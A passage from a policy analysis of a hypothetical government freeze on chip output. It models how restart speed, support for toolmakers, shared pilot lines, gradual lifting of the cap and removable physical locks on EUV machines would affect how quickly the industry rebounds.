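| Toolmakers | Buy a few machines each year | Stop all orders |
| New sites | Allow empty buildings and power lines | Ban construction |
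| Lifting the freeze | Remove the cap at once and guarantee purchases | Raise the cap a little each year |

Paying for idle fabs and retained teams mainly shortens the restart. Suppose a freeze lasts three years, the trend is 30 percent annual growth, and output grows 50 percent a year after the restart. If the restart takes a year, output is back on trend 8.3 years after the freeze ends. A six-month restart reduces that to 6.9 years, and a two-year restart raises it to 11.2, because a longer restart also leaves more catching up to do.

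The toolmakers have a larger effect, because they limit growth for many years. If neglecting ASML and Zeiss lowered growth after the freeze from 50 to 40 percent, returning to trend would take 15 years instead of 8.3. Ordering a dozen EUV machines a year, at a few hundred million euros each, would do more to preserve the chance of catching up than spending the same money on empty fabs. Governments that wanted a slow rebound could restrict toolmaking and let existing fabs keep making chips for phones and cars, which would annoy consumers much less than closing the fabs.

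Pilot lines would mainly affect how good the chips were after the freeze. The Fortune commentary proposes that chip companies share research costs with each other and with universities to survive a slump in AI. During an output-only freeze, governments could similarly ask TSMC, Samsung and Intel to share a pilot line. A shared line would be cheaper to run and easier to inspect than three separate ones, but the companies would have to reveal process secrets to each other.

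Lifting a freeze gradually can keep the delay growing after production resumes. If governments raised the cap 20 percent a year while the trend was 30 percent, the industry would fall another four months behind each year. AI Impacts recommends something like this for limits on AI training, preferring a ceiling that rises slowly to one that ends after a set time. It notes that a ceiling could end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, a government changed its mind, or a rival's progress frightened politicians into repealing it.

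A schedule for raising the cap works only while governments enforce it, so it would be worthless in those cases. Closed toolmaking plants and scattered teams would still slow the rebound after the law was gone. Planners who fear a collapse would therefore also need at least one physical obstacle, and they could choose one they can remove later. For instance, inspectors could take a hard-to-copy part out of each idle EUV machine and hold it in a third country until the members agreed to restart. The owners would have to keep maintaining the machines, because returning the part wouldn't restart a machine that had decayed for five years.
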